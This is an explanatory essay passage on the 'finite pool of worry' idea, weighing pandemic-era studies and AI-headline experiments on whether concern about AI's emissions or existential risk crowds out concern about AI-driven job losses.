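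Psychologists use the term "finite pool of worry" for the idea that people have limited emotional resources, so a new threat makes them worry less about old ones. The Covid-19 pandemic provided a natural test because it was a new threat that suddenly affected almost everyone.

*Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2023) tracked worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As people became more concerned about Covid-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry about it less. *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues) surveyed 1,858 British people in April 2019 and again in June 2020, and found little sign that concern about the climate had fallen. *Moral Bandwidth and Environmental Concerns in the Time of COVID* (Berazneva, Graeber and colleagues, 2023) compared Germans'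 answers before and after Chancellor Merkel's televised address of 18 March 2020. Environmental concern did not fall after the address, and may have risen.

Some evidence does suggest that worry about one threat can reduce worry about another. Marginal Revolution's *The finite pool of worry* (2022) quotes a study of Twitter posts from 2019 to 2021, which found that posts about climate change expressed less fear and anger as Covid-19 cases and deaths rose. However, the tone of posts is a poor measure of public worry, because most people never post about the climate.

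The closest test for AI comes from Hoes and Gilardi, who ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The headlines about the threat to humanity made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms, including job losses. In one experiment, participants who read these headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result fell just short of statistical significance after adjustment for the number of tests. The effect did not reappear in a later experiment with 4,800 people.

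These experiments test the complaint only indirectly, because nobody in them read about data centres and then answered questions about jobs. They also measure reactions to a few headlines, not to years of news coverage. Still, together with the pandemic studies, they make it unlikely that worrying about AI's emissions stops people from worrying about their jobs.

Distraction is more plausible in institutions than in individuals, because a newspaper has limited space and a legislature has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Governments have done more about data centres than about displaced workers. The distraction argument would predict this, but it could also be because a data centre needs permits and a grid connection, so officials have to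 decide on it, whereas no official has to approve a company's choice to stop hiring graduates.

Environmental campaigns can also focus on the wrong environmental problem. In *Using ChatGPT is not bad for the environment*, Masley calls discouraging people from using chatbots a "pointless distraction for the climate movement", because cleaner power grids would cut emissions far more. Some critics accuse him of creating a distraction himself by discussing single prompts instead of AI's total impact, which they consider more important. He replies that one article cannot cover every effect, and that he wants people to spend less time on their personal footprints and more on the grid.

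In research Climate Power published in March 2026, AI ranked 30th of 40 issues in importance to Americans but was rising faster than any other. Concerns about AI's emissions and its effect on jobs can therefore both grow at the expense of issues unrelated to AI.
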